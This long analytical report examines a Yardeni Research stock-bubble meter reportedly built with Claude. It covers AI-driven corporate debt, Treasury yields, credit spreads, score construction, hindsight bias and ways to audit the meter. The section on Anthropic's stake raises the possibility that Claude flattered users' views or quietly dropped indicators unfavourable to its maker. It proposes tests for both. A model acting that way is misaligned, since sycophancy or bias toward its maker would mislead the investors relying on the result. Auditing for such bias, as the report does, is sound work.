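These probabilities are for banking crises, not bear markets, so they can't be compared directly with the meter's 9%. The United States had a severe bear market after 2000 without a banking crisis. The study is still useful here because it measures how much people borrow, while a spread measures the extra interest they pay. Lenders compete to lend in a credit boom, so spreads are often narrow while debt is piling up. Narrow spreads may therefore be a symptom of the boom rather than a sign that credit is healthy.

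It is unclear whether the United States met the study's test in October 2026. AI companies were borrowing heavily, but the test uses the debt of all businesses over three years. Companies worldwide had raised roughly $450 billion for AI by late October, equal to about 1.4% of annual US output, and some of it replaced older debt.

### Treasury yields and the Fed in October 2026

On October 15, when the ten-year Treasury yield was 5.10%, Yardeni put the two-year yield at 4.77% and the thirty-year yield at 5.43%. The day before, the ten-year yield had briefly passed 5.30% after a report of unexpectedly high inflation, according to Phillips and Peck (2026) in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*. The ten-year yield had been a little over 4% in October 2025. Its rise of about one percentage point in a year is close to the rise before the March 2000 peak and larger than the rises before the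 1973 and 2022 peaks.

On October 26, Yardeni described the ten-year yield as near the upper end of its "old normal" range of 4% to 5%, and at its highest level since 2007. Eleven days earlier it was 5.10%, which is above that range, so either the yield had fallen since then or he was using the range loosely. The yield had closed just below 5% in October 2023, so a new high since 2007 had to be about 5% or above. For judging the trigger, "about 5%" is the safest reading of both posts.

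The Fed had only begun to tighten. It raised its rate in September 2026 for the first time in three years, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains high* (2026). That returned the rate to its November 2025 level. On October 28 the Fed's rate-setting committee voted 10–2 to keep it between 3.75% and 4% and described inflation as "elevated" (Dow Jones, *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement*, 2026). Both dissenters, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, wanted another quarter-point increase, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Holds Target Range at 3.75% to 4% in 10-2 Vote* (2026). By comparison, the Fed had raised its rate by 1.25 points in the year before the 2000 peak and by more than 2 points in the year before the 1973 peak.

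Bond investors expected more rate increases. The two-year yield is roughly the average policy rate they expect over the next two years, plus a small premium. At 4.77%, it was about 0.9 points above the middle of the Fed's range, enough for about three quarter-point increases. But in October 2026 the ten-year yield was still a third of a point above the two-year yield. Before the peaks of 2000 and 2007, it had fallen below the two-year yield, which usually means that investors expect the Fed to cut rates in a weakening economy.

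Yardeni was not alarmed by the rise in yields because he thought it came mostly from a strong economy. If so, faster profit growth could offset the higher discount rate, as in the example of the company worth 25 times its profit. But his two mid-October posts describe growth differently. On October 15 he credited growth in "nominal" output, which includes inflation, while on October 17 he wrote only of better economic growth. The difference matters because inflation makes the Fed raise rates, and an inflation report sent the ten-year yield above 5.30%. Real growth was probably part of the cause, since the Fed's statement described economic activity as "expanding at a strong pace", but the posts don't show how much it contributed.

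Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, drew the opposite conclusion from the same yields. He warned that the AI bubble could pop when the ten-year yield "decisively breaches" 5%, according to *Stocks are in a late-stage bubble and poised to crash 21%* (Ma, 2026). He reasons that 5% has been the top of the yield's range since the dot-com era, and that a government owing more than a year's national output will compete harder with companies for lenders' money. He expects big AI projects to have more trouble selling both bonds and shares. Yardeni's figure for October 15 was above 5%, but a tenth of a point for a few days is hardly decisive. Sharma didn't specify how far above 5% the yield must go or for how long, so his test is hard to score. The table of past peaks doesn't support a fixed threshold either, since bear markets have begun with the ten-year yield anywhere from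 1.5% to 8.8%.

### Credit spreads for strong and weak borrowers

Spreads in October 2026 depended heavily on the borrower. The table combines bond spreads with the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against a borrower's default. A swap's price is an annual premium, given as a percentage of the insured debt, and is roughly comparable to a spread.

| Borrower | Spread or premium (percentage points) | For comparison |
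|---|---|---|
| US investment-grade companies | 0.87, about October 23 | Ten-year average of about 1.09 |
| Investment-grade companies worldwide | 1.29, October 22 | Widest since May 2025 |
| US junk-rated companies | 3.16, October 13 | Average since the late 1990s of a little over 5 |
| US companies rated CCC, deep in junk territory | 12.67, October 13 | 9.04 in early May |
| Oracle (default swap) | 2.88, October 14 | A record |
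| SoftBank (default swap) | 4.24, October 14 | Up 0.24 overnight |
| CoreWeave (default swap) | Above 10, October 14 | About 5.5 at the end of June |

The two investment-grade figures come from 杨's *全球投资级企业债利差创一年半新高，AI融资潮冲击信用市场*, a Chinese-language article that reports Bloomberg's data. The junk and CCC spreads and CoreWeave's June premium come from MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). The other default-swap prices come from *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, a Reuters story carried by KSL.

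If lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, as is usually assumed, a premium of 10% a year implies roughly a 17% chance of default each year, and Oracle's 2.88% implies roughly 5%. The true chances are probably lower, because sellers of the insurance also want to be paid for bearing the risk.

CoreWeave rents out AI computing power and borrows heavily to build it. In April it sold $2.75 billion of bonds at an interest rate of 9.75%. On October 14 the bonds were trading at 81 cents on the dollar, yielding more than 15%. CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% that day. S&P rates the company in the B category, above CCC, but Brian Therien, an analyst at the brokerage Edward Jones, told MarketWatch that its bonds were trading more like CCC ones.

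Lenders had been much keener a few months earlier. Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, reports that the builder Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion in June for a data center that CoreWeave would use, at 7%, down from 10% in November 2025. The bonds are from different companies and carry different risks, but such a large swing in less than a year suggests that October's prices reflected investors' mood as well as a careful estimate of defaults. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told his staff that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally".

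The hyperscalers were in a far better position. In his October 26 post, Yardeni wrote that their borrowing costs had not broadly surged relative to Treasuries, and that lenders regarded them almost as "proxy sovereigns", meaning nearly as safe as governments. Other evidence suggests this view is slightly too calm. Default-swap prices for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also hit records in mid-October, although they stayed far below Oracle's. Alphabet had to offer buyers a large discount to complete a bond sale in August, according to Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). The fund managers Reuters interviewed were worried about how many more of Alphabet's bonds they would have to buy, not about a default.

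Borrowing was not cheap, even though spreads were narrow. In mid-October the average junk-rated company was paying about 8.1%, made up of a Treasury yield of about 5% and a spread of 3.2 points. A different index put the average at 8.41% on October 14, the highest in 18 months, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). A company refinancing its debt has to pay the whole rate, so anyone who checks only the spread will miss much of the pressure on borrowers.

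### How companies pay for the building boom

Until recently, the biggest technology companies could pay for data centers with cash from their operations. Free cash flow is what is left of that cash after spending on buildings and equipment. If a company takes in $170 billion from its operations and spends $200 billion on data centers, its free cash flow is minus $30 billion, and it has to borrow, sell shares or use its savings.

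Alphabet and Meta had reached this point, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). Ma reported an expectation that the top hyperscalers' combined free cash flow would turn negative in 2027.

Bonds fill much of the gap. Goldman Sachs expects the hyperscalers to issue a record $420 billion of debt in 2027, 60% more than its 2026 estimate, which works out to about $260 billion. John Lloyd of the asset manager Janus Henderson expects nearly $1 trillion in 2027 when other companies' borrowing for AI is included. Meta said in a quarterly filing that it was considering raising hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. The 杨 article reports that Meta's spending commitments grew from about $700 billion in July to about $825 billion, and that the company wants to secure money before its competitors use up the available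 sources.

*AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports a related complaint from credit strategists, who say companies give investors little notice of bond sales that will go on for years. Many bond funds limit how much they can hold of any one borrower or industry. Once a fund is near its limit, it will buy more only at a higher yield, however safe the borrower is.

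Companies such as CoreWeave have fewer choices. They borrow at junk rates against the rent they expect from customers, often for only a few years, so they depend on refinancing. CoreWeave reported $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), while the October Reuters story put it at nearly $50 billion. The difference may reflect new borrowing over the summer or different ways of counting debt. At 9.75%, the interest on the April bonds is $268 million a year. Replacing them at 15% would raise that to about $413 million. The same rate increase on all $35.6 billion would add nearly $1.9 billion a year, but only as old debt came due. David Royal, the chief investment officer of the financial firm Thrivent, said of such borrowers that "you can't refinance it at 15%".

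Some strong companies have also promised to cover part of weaker companies' debts. According to a social-media post reproduced in Mark (2026), *If AI demand stalls, the first crack shows up in credit spreads*, Bloomberg counted about $70 billion in such promises, and Nvidia guarantees up to 25% of some loans for buying chips. A reposted comment is weak evidence for the amount, but if the arrangements are close to that size, Nvidia would lose money on the guarantee as well as future sales when a customer failed.

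### Can bond investors deflate the bubble without bursting it?

In his October 17 post, Yardeni argued that the trouble in AI bonds was healthy. He wrote that lenders were charging "dodgier" borrowers more, naming CoreWeave and Oracle. This should stop the worst projects while the strongest companies carry on. Investors who sold AI bonds were buying Treasuries, which lowered yields for everyone else. He doubted there would be a recession or a credit crunch across the economy. If some borrowers did fail, he expected the giant technology companies, with the government's protection, to clean up.

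Mid-October's events partly support him. On October 14 and 15, Treasury yields fell despite two bad inflation reports, and he attributed this to worry about AI. Lenders were also still offering easy terms to companies outside AI. Reuters reported in September that these companies' bond spreads were near historic lows and that buyers were competing for bonds from drug companies and insurers. If fear had been spreading through the whole credit market, those bonds should have weakened too.

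Falling Treasury yields are only weak reassurance, because yields can also fall when investors are fleeing riskier debt. The ten-year yield fell from above 5% in June 2007 to about 4.5% in October as investors moved from mortgage bonds to safer assets, and a financial crisis still followed.

Yardeni's posts are also in tension with each other. On October 15, Yardeni wrote that doubts about returns were raising borrowing costs and could ultimately slow investment. He cited an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data-center operators will need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn healthy returns, against projected revenue of $3.6 trillion. Two days later he was not convinced that higher borrowing costs would slow capital spending much, because shortages of labor and materials, along with local opposition, were already holding up construction. It is hard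 to see what would deflate the bubble if spending doesn't slow. But a slowdown would reduce sales at suppliers such as Nvidia, and the forecasts of record profits that support today's share prices would then be too high.

His argument can avoid this problem if spending moves from weak companies to strong ones and the total stays about the same. For example, Microsoft would build a data center that CoreWeave canceled. Shareholders in the weak companies would lose money, but chipmakers would keep their orders. This is possible, but the strong companies would have to raise even more money just as bond funds are asking them for better terms. If the giants instead rescued failing borrowers by taking them over, they would also take on the borrowers' debts and half-finished buildings, so the losses would move to the companies that make up 40% of the S&P 500.

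The shares of companies with little debt trouble of their own offer some evidence of contagion, the spread of stress from weak borrowers to strong ones. Phillips and Peck reported that an index of semiconductor stocks fell for six sessions in a row through October 14, and that several companies had delayed their IPOs, including Firmus, an Australian data-center operator backed by Nvidia. But the index was down only 7.5% for the month, which is too little to call a crash. Stephanie Link of Hightower Advisors told MarketWatch that the stress was mostly "contained" to the weakest junk borrowers. She also said bond traders tend to notice problems well before stock investors do.

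The comparison with 2007 has limits. Banks had borrowed heavily to hold mortgage bonds, so losses on those bonds threatened the whole financial system. It is unclear how much AI debt banks hold now, or how much they have lent to the funds that hold it. The telecom bust may be a better guide. Lenders lost heavily on telecom bonds, but the banks survived and the 2001 recession was mild. The S&P 500 still fell by about half. So even if Yardeni is right that there will be no credit crunch or recession, shareholders could still face a bear market.

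His case is also stronger for the hyperscalers' bonds than for AI shares. Alphabet can protect its lenders at any time by building fewer data centers, which would bring its free cash flow back above zero, but doing so would hurt the companies that sell it chips. Later evidence was mixed. EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026) reported in November that investment-grade spreads had widened by only 0.11 points while the S&P 500 fell nearly 10%. But Oracle's default-swap premium reached a record 3.85 points on December 4, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

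### What "not fully emerged" can mean

Yardeni Research's phrase fairly describes broad measures of credit in October 2026. Investment-grade and junk spreads were both below their long-run averages, and two-year yields had not risen above ten-year ones. For AI borrowers with weak finances, however, the credit trigger had emerged. The phrase is also harder to defend for interest rates. The ten-year yield had climbed by about a percentage point in a year to around 5%, the Fed had started to raise its rate, and investors expected further increases. By the standard of the earlier peaks, the interest-rate trigger had largely emerged.

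The meter's thresholds are not established, so it is unclear how the firm weighed these signs. If the meter averages a dozen indicators, calm investment-grade spreads would offset a 15% yield at CoreWeave. Giving extra weight to the borrowers funding the boom would produce a much worse reading on the same day.

James Reilly of the research firm Capital Economics was gloomier in September. He wrote that most of the factors he considers were at or near levels that preceded past market peaks, and he forecast that the S&P 500 would fall 21% in 2027, from 8,250 to 6,500. Ma lists these factors as valuations, expected earnings growth, free cash flow, concentration and share issuance. Apart from free cash flow, they are poor guides to whether companies can borrow. Reilly and Yardeni Research could therefore agree on nearly every number and still disagree about the danger, because they were checking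 different indicators.

The history also makes the phrase less reassuring. Before five of the six peaks in the table, the Baa spread was narrower than a year earlier, so an analyst using it could have reported at the top of the market that the credit trigger had not emerged. Even in the worst case, the spread did not average more than 3 points until February 2008, when the S&P 500 was already more than 10% below its peak.

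## How the score is built and how to check Claude's work

To produce its findings, the meter must include a rule for calling a market a bubble, some measure of credit and interest rates, and a way to match the present with past periods and follow each one for two years. Its inputs, weights, thresholds and starting date are unknown. The free parts of the firm's posts of October 17, 21 and 26 cover AI debt, profits and Treasury yields but don't mention the meter, though paying subscribers may have seen more.

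Claude's role is also unknown. "Built with Claude" could mean that Claude wrote code to an economist's specification, gathered the data, chose the indicators or interpreted the results. An outsider can check code the same way no matter who wrote it. If Claude chose the indicators, that choice is harder to check, because Claude's training text includes many accounts of the crashes that the indicators are supposed to predict.

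The firm's October posts suggest some likely inputs, though it may have used none of them. On October 26, Yardeni listed high borrowing costs, uncertain returns on investment, and doubts about whether there is enough capital for everyone's AI plans. Five days earlier, in *Irrational Exuberance In S&P 500 FEMO?*, Yardeni (2026) separated "fabulous earnings momentum" from the fear of missing out, which he measures with P/E ratios.

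### From indicators to a score

Analysts usually build a gauge like this by choosing indicators, converting each one to a common scale, combining them using weights, and setting a threshold above which the total counts as a warning.

BCA Research (2025), another firm that sells market analysis, has published the components of its bubble indicator for US shares, which starts in the 1920s. The indicator combines extreme overvaluation, mania-like investor psychology and "overbought" conditions, meaning that prices have risen unusually far and fast. BCA measures overvaluation by adjusting the Shiller ratio for interest rates, much as Lamont does.

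The choice of indicators alone can determine the result. The forward P/E and the Shiller ratio still disagreed on November 20, when Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026) showed charts of both, taking the forward P/E chart from Yardeni's own website. The same problem affects the triggers. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, points out that the spread on junk bonds widened before the share-price peaks of 2000 and 2007. The spread on Baa bonds narrowed slightly before the 2000 peak, so a gauge that used it instead would have missed the warning from junk bonds.

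The next step is to put the indicators on a common scale, because a P/E ratio of 18 and a credit spread of 3 points can't be added together. Analysts often do this by turning each reading into a percentile of the indicator's own history. If today's reading is higher than 388 of an indicator's 400 monthly readings, it is at the 97th percentile.

A percentile depends on when the history starts. A ten-year Treasury yield of 5.1% is near the top of its range since 2008, but only about the middle of its range since the early 1960s. Percentiles also don't reflect added danger at the extremes, because an indicator already at a record high can double without its percentile changing.

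The weights can come from judgment or from fitting, which means having a computer find the weights that would best have flagged past crashes. *CASSANDRA*, an online gauge of the AI boom, gives 25% each to valuation and the wider economy, 20% to business fundamentals, and 15% each to the supply chain and the adoption of AI. It describes these weights as a judgment, "not fitted". Judgment is often safer, because there have been so few major market peaks that a computer free to adjust five weights can often find a combination that fits them by luck.

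*CASSANDRA*'s adoption measure includes downloads of open-weight models but excludes paid access to GPT, Claude and Gemini, even though its creators acknowledge that those models account for most use. *CASSANDRA* also drops any category that lacks enough data. If the remaining weights then scale up to fill the gap, losing the adoption category would raise the weight on valuation from 25% to about 29% without anyone having decided that valuation mattered more.

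### An invented example

Suppose an analyst uses three bubble indicators and two triggers. Every number in this example, including the thresholds, is invented rather than taken from Yardeni Research. The analyst reports a bubble if the bubble score is at least 75, and says the triggers have emerged if the trigger score is at least 70.

| Indicator | Percentile | Equal weights | Alternative weights |
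|---|---|---|---|
| Shiller ratio | 97 | One third | 25% |
| Forward P/E | 55 | One third | 50% |
| Net share issuance | 88 | One third | 25% |
| **Bubble score** | | **80** | **73.75** |
| Rise in the ten-year Treasury yield over a year | 84 | 50% | 75% |
| Junk-bond spread | 30 | 50% | 25% |
| **Trigger score** | | **57** | **70.5** |

With equal weights, the bubble score is (97 + 55 + 88) ÷ 3 = 80, and the trigger score is (84 + 30) ÷ 2 = 57. The analyst would report a bubble whose triggers had not fully emerged, which is what Yardeni Research found.

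The alternative weights reverse the verdict, even though the market data are the same. The analyst would now report that there is no bubble but that the triggers have emerged. These weights are easy to defend, since someone could reasonably think that past profits are of little use in judging AI companies, or that Treasury yields have been a better warning sign than credit spreads.

The individual percentiles are therefore more useful than the final score. In this example, the bubble score could be anywhere from 55 to 97, depending on the weights. If the three readings had been 97, 92 and 88, the score would have been at least 88 under any weights. Yardeni Research could remove much of the doubt about its bubble finding by publishing the threshold and each indicator's percentile, even if it kept its weights private.

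The analyst also has to decide which direction counts as dangerous. The example treats a wide junk-bond spread as the warning. Strategists at Bank of America do nearly the opposite, counting loosening credit conditions as one of their ten "bear market signposts" (Fortune, 2025). Both views make sense, because easy credit feeds a boom and tight credit can end it. If the analyst followed the bank's approach, a spread at the 30th percentile would score 70 instead of 30. With equal weights, the trigger score would rise from 57 to 77, and the triggers would have emerged.

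One reason to keep the bubble score apart from the trigger score is that averaging them can give very different markets the same number. The equal-weight average here would be 68.5, but a fairly priced market in a severe credit squeeze, with a bubble score of 57 and a trigger score of 80, would also get 68.5. Investors in the first market have to worry about how far prices could fall, and those in the second about whether companies can pay their debts. Yardeni Research reported its findings on the bubble and the triggers separately.

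### Luke Lango's checklist

Luke Lango, an analyst at the investment publisher InvestorPlace, has a gauge that counts warning signs, without percentiles or weights. Kiplinger's *The AI Boom Has a Warning System. Here's What It's Saying Now* explains the method and reports that 7 of 13 signals were "lit" on October 28.

Lango sorts the signals into three stages. "Froth" covers cheap and plentiful money, "Cracks" covers trouble raising more of it, and "Confirmation" covers canceled chip orders and empty data centers. He rates each signal as clear, watch, flashing or triggered. A signal becomes triggered when its "tripwire" happens, a specific event that he writes down in advance. His score is the number of signals that are flashing or triggered.

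The tripwires are the best part of the design. For debt-funded spending, one tripwire is that at least two of the big cloud companies spend more cash than they bring in. Lango rated this signal as flashing in October. *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?* (Lango, 2026) changed the rating to triggered on November 15 because free cash flow had turned negative at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Anyone can check that against the companies' accounts. Yardeni Research may have equally specific rules, but an outsider who hasn't seen them can't tell whether the firm would recognize a trigger.

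Lango's total score is less informative. *Our 13-Signal AI Bubble Checklist Says the Peak Isn’t Here Yet* (Lango, 2026) reports a score of 7 on October 25. Three weeks later, in November, the score was still 7 even though one of the signals had worsened, because a flashing signal and a triggered one count the same.

The score also depends less on the tripwires than it seems to. A signal is flashing when trouble is "clearly present" but has not reached the tripwire, which is a judgment call. On October 28, only two of the seven lit signals had hit their tripwires, so a strict count would have been 2 of 13.

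The denominator is also a problem, because three of the 13 signals belong to the Confirmation stage, which Lango says begins after the market has peaked. In October, all three Froth signals and four of the seven Cracks signals were lit, but none of the Confirmation signals were. If the stages work as intended, the score can't go much above 10 before the peak, so 7 of 13 means about 7 of 10 possible advance warnings.

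A count is also hard to interpret without knowing what it was before earlier crashes. Lango chose signals that he says appeared before past technology busts, but it is unclear how many of the 13 were present before each bust, or how often seven were present without a bust following. Bank of America's ten signposts do have a benchmark, because about 70% of them were present at past market peaks. Six were present in October 2025, about one short of that level, but the S&P 500 was higher a year later.

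The same Fortune article shows how much a count of warning signs depends on the threshold. The index was expensive on all 20 of the bank's valuation measures, but above its dot-com level on only nine.

Lango and Yardeni Research reached similar conclusions, that the boom is at a dangerous stage but has not clearly peaked. Lango gives no odds, but he publishes his rules. Yardeni Research has not published the rules behind its published odds.

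### How hindsight gets into a gauge

A gauge that would have signaled every past crash in advance may still be useless, because its designer knew when the crashes happened. Look-ahead bias means testing a forecasting rule with information that was not available at the time. The data can introduce this bias even when the designer is careful.

For example, the Shiller ratio was about 28 in December 1996, when Greenspan spoke of irrational exuberance. That was above the 99th percentile of readings from 1881 up to that month, since only a few months in 1929 had been higher. But the ratio has been above 28 for much of the time since, so the December 1996 reading is only at about the 90th percentile of the history up to 2026.

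Suppose a gauge gives a warning above the 95th percentile. An investor using it in 1996 would have received a warning, but no bear market followed within two years. An analyst who tests the gauge today, with percentiles from the whole history, would find no warning in December 1996. The test would leave out the false alarm, so the gauge would look more accurate than it could have been in practice.

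Revised data cause a similar problem. The US government first estimated that the economy shrank at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, and later revised this to more than 8%. Testing a gauge with the revised figure uses information that nobody had in January 2009. This problem affects gauges that use profits, debt or economic output, but not those that use only market prices, because share prices and Treasury yields are not revised in this way.

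Hindsight can also influence the choice of indicators. If 200 useless indicators were each as likely to rise as to fall before any given market peak, each would have a 1 in 64 chance of rising before all six peaks since 1973, so about three would have a perfect record by luck. Hindsight can mislead a human economist too, and Yardeni has worked through most of those crashes. But a language model makes it easy to try hundreds of indicators in an afternoon, and it may suggest the ones that look good in hindsight without anyone running a test.

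Some errors in the code don't stop the program from running. Claude might fill a gap in a monthly series with the next available value, which takes one short command and would put March's figure into February. Or the code might date a company's fourth-quarter profits to December 31, although the company reports them in February. In both cases the chart would look fine, but the gauge would seem to give warnings earlier than it really could.

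### Experiments on what language models remember

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested whether language models can forecast past events without recalling the outcomes. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in October 2023, for the values of economic indicators and share prices on particular dates, and compared its answers with the record. The model could often give the exact number for dates before the end of its training data, but not for later ones. Its recall was perfect on some dates and poor on others, with no obvious pattern that a researcher could correct for.

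They then tried to fix this by telling the model to use only information available up to a certain date and forecast what came next, but its forecasts were still about as accurate as its memory. Hiding names did not work well either, because the model could often identify a company from a few clues in the text. They concluded that a good forecast for a period covered by a model's training data is not evidence that the model can forecast.

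*Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), describes errors that matter more for gathering data. The models the researchers tested recalled some recent statistics precisely but were less accurate for earlier periods. They sometimes blended the first published figure with later revisions, and mixed up figures from neighboring periods. When the researchers asked what data was available on a given day, the models were likely to include figures that the government had not yet released. If Yardeni Research had Claude supply historical numbers from memory instead of downloading them, the meter could contain errors like these.

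The bias is sometimes small. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv, Manela and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of models, each trained only on text that existed by a certain date. When used to predict the next day's stock returns from financial news, they produced trading results comparable to those of a much larger ordinary model, so hindsight had given the ordinary model only a modest advantage. But few people write about how a particular stock moved on a given day, while thousands of books and articles cover the crash of 2000, so a model's hindsight is probably much stronger for the events that matter to a bubble gauge.

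These experiments used older models, and none tested the meter. Their relevance depends on what Claude did. If an economist chose the indicators and Claude only wrote code to calculate them, Claude's memory of past crashes would hardly matter, because the code gives the same score whatever Claude remembers. If Claude chose the indicators, the meter's record on past crashes would be much less trustworthy. And if the firm asked Claude to rate how dangerous the market looked on a past date, such as March 2000, that part of the record would be nearly useless as evidence.

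### Five checks, in order

Anyone checking Claude's work needs the raw data and their sources, the code, the instructions that the firm gave Claude, and the exact version of Claude, since a later version may behave differently. A log of the indicators that the firm tried and rejected would be especially valuable, because an indicator deserves more trust if it was the only one tried than if it was the best of 200.

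A second programmer should **rebuild the score** with new code written from a description of the method, because running the firm's code again would only repeat its mistakes. The two scores can then be compared month by month. If they differ by 15 points in 1987, one of the programs has an error or the description is incomplete. This check is the cheapest of the five and would catch most of the silent errors described above, but it would not show whether the method is any good.

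**The checker should recalculate the score for each past month using only the figures available then**, with percentiles based only on earlier readings. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis has an archive, ALFRED, that shows many economic series as they were before revision. Analysts' past profit forecasts are harder to get and usually cost money. A warning before the 2007 peak should not count as a success if it appears only in the revised data.

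The checker should remove an entire boom and bust, such as 1995 to 2002, choose the weights and thresholds from the remaining years, and then calculate the score for the missing years. Removing random months would not work, because adjacent months such as February and March 2000 are so similar that the answer would still be in the data.

Suppose a gauge warns before five of six peaks when its designer can see all six, but before only three when each peak is hidden from the designer in turn. The drop from five to three roughly measures how much the gauge's record depended on hindsight. The two-standard-deviation rule from GMO (2026) shows why this test is worth doing, because it had a perfect record on American stock bubbles until the one that peaked in December 2021.

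The checker can withhold the 1990s from the code that sets the weights, but not from Claude, which learned about the dot-com crash in training. The test is therefore reliable for the weights and thresholds, but much less reliable for indicators that Claude suggested. A model like those of He and colleagues, trained only on text from before 1995, could partly solve this problem if it were capable enough to suggest sensible indicators. The other solution is to wait and test the indicators on events after Claude's training data end.

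The checker should give the original instructions to Claude and to a model from another company, several times each, because a model can give different answers to the same request. Suppose Claude's bubble scores range from 72 to 86 over ten attempts, and the other model's range from 70 to 88. The choice of model would make little difference, but if the threshold for a bubble were 75, the verdict would depend partly on which attempt the firm published. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they have learned from many of the same books and articles about past crashes.

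### Anthropic's stake in the answer

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a lot to gain from confidence in AI. According to Kiplinger, the chipmaker Broadcom agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion toward a $125 billion lease of chips, and banks were arranging a record $60 billion of debt to buy chips for Anthropic to lease. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when the meter came out. By November 24, Ansari was treating the offering as a test of whether investors were paying too much for AI's promise (*Why Anthropic’s Public Debut Could Be a Reality Check*, 2026).

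Anthropic is also part of what a bubble gauge would measure. Two of the three signals in Lango's Froth stage are loans from suppliers to their customers and record stock sales, and he uses Anthropic as an example of both. If the meter has similar inputs, Claude may have helped decide how much its maker's borrowing and share sales should count.

None of this shows that the result is biased. For an AI company about to sell shares, the meter's finding of a bubble is bad publicity, but the low odds of a bear market are good. The reading also matches what Yardeni already thought, so it can be explained without assuming that Claude is biased.

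Evidence of an effect would have to come from comparisons. The checker could give Claude the same task with the AI companies relabeled as railway or biotechnology companies. If Claude repeatedly recommended counting share sales and supplier loans as warning signs for railways but not for AI, that would be a reason for concern. The disguise would have to be good, because models easily identify companies from clues. A human analyst working without a model would be a better comparison than OpenAI's or Google's models, because those companies also benefit from high AI share prices.

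The log of the original work could provide more direct evidence. A reader might find that Claude dropped an indicator that made AI companies look bad and gave no good reason, or that a Yardeni economist chose to drop it, in which case Anthropic's interests played no part.

Claude might also have leaned toward the opinion of the people using it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, found that five AI assistants, including versions of Claude, tended to give answers that matched the user's stated views. Newer models may do this less. A checker could test for it by giving Claude the same data and instructions twice, saying once that the user is an economist who expects the "Roaring 2020s" to continue and once that the user is an economist who expects a crash. If the two readings clearly differed, the meter's agreement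 with Yardeni would be even weaker evidence that he is right.

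## What the 9% figure means

Even if the meter's code passed every check, readers could still misunderstand the 9%. It is a frequency. Yardeni Research took past periods that resembled the present, looked at the two years after each one, and found a bear market in 9% of them:

9% = similar periods with a bear market in the next 24 months ÷ all similar periods

The 9% figure works as a forecast only if October 2026 is like a period drawn at random from that group. If it differs in a way that matters, such as how much companies are borrowing to build data centers, the true odds could be much higher or lower.

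It is unknown how the firm defined "similar", how many periods qualified, and whether a period is a single month or a whole episode such as the late-1990s boom. The firm might have looked for months with a similar overall score, or for months when each of a dozen indicators was close to its current value. The second method would find far fewer months, because two dates with similar valuations and interest rates often have very different credit conditions.

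It is also unclear which date the firm treats as the start of a bear market. The S&P 500 peaked in March 2000 but did not close 20% below that peak until March 2001. A bear market therefore began within two years of January 1999 if it is dated from the peak, but not if it is dated from the 20% loss.

The Cambridge and London Business School index that Wilkins described gives a 97% chance that a bubble exists, whereas the 9% is how often a bear market followed within a set time. Both figures could be right if bubbles usually last more than two years after an observer can spot them.

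### How often bear markets start

A reader can't tell whether 9% is high or low without the base rate, which is how often bear markets happen over all periods. Measured by closing prices, the S&P 500 has fallen at least 20% from a peak 11 times since 1950.

| Peak | Low | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| August 1956 | October 1957 | 22% |
| December 1961 | June 1962 | 28% |
| February 1966 | October 1966 | 22% |
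| November 1968 | May 1970 | 36% |
| January 1973 | October 1974 | 48% |
| November 1980 | August 1982 | 27% |
| August 1987 | December 1987 | 34% |
| March 2000 | October 2002 | 49% |
| October 2007 | March 2009 | 57% |
| February 2020 | March 2020 | 34% |
| January 2022 | October 2022 | 25% |

Eleven bear markets in about 76 years is 0.145 a year, or 0.29 in two years. If they start at random at that average rate, the chance of none in two years is exp(−0.29), or about 75%. The chance of at least one is

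1 − exp(−2 × 11/76) ≈ 25%

Counting months directly gives a slightly higher figure. There are 899 month-ends from January 1950 to November 2024, the last one with a full two years of history after it. A bear market's peak came within 24 months after 263 of them, or 29%. The count is higher because the 11 peaks were spread more evenly than random events would be, so their two-year windows hardly overlap.

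The base rate is lower under a stricter definition of a bear market. An investor may care only about the index falling 20% below its level on the day of the reading, which happens less often than a 20% fall from a later, higher peak. Measured by month-end levels, the index fell 20% below its starting level within two years in about 18% of cases. If Yardeni Research counted bear markets this way, its 9% should be compared with 18% rather than 25%.

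The index fell by between 18.9% and 19.9%, just short of a bear market, on six other occasions, which began in 1976, 1990, 1998, 2011, 2018 and 2025. Counting those as bear markets would raise the total to 17 and the two-year chance to 36%. Ma reported that Capital Economics' forecast for 2027 was a fall from 8,250 to 6,500, which would pass the 20% threshold by about one percentage point. If the index stopped at 6,650 instead, it would have lost 19.4%, and the meter's statistic would presumably treat 2027 as a year without a bear market.

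### Is a bubble safer than an average period?

Taken literally, the 9% means that a bubble whose triggers have not fully emerged is about a third as likely to lead to a bear market as an average period since 1950. Even by the stricter definition, it is half as likely. This is surprising, because a bubble is supposed to make a large fall likely.

The 9% figure could still be true. Rising markets often keep rising for a while, and bear markets may not start unless credit tightens or interest rates rise. If so, a market where neither is happening would be safer than average for some time, however high its prices.

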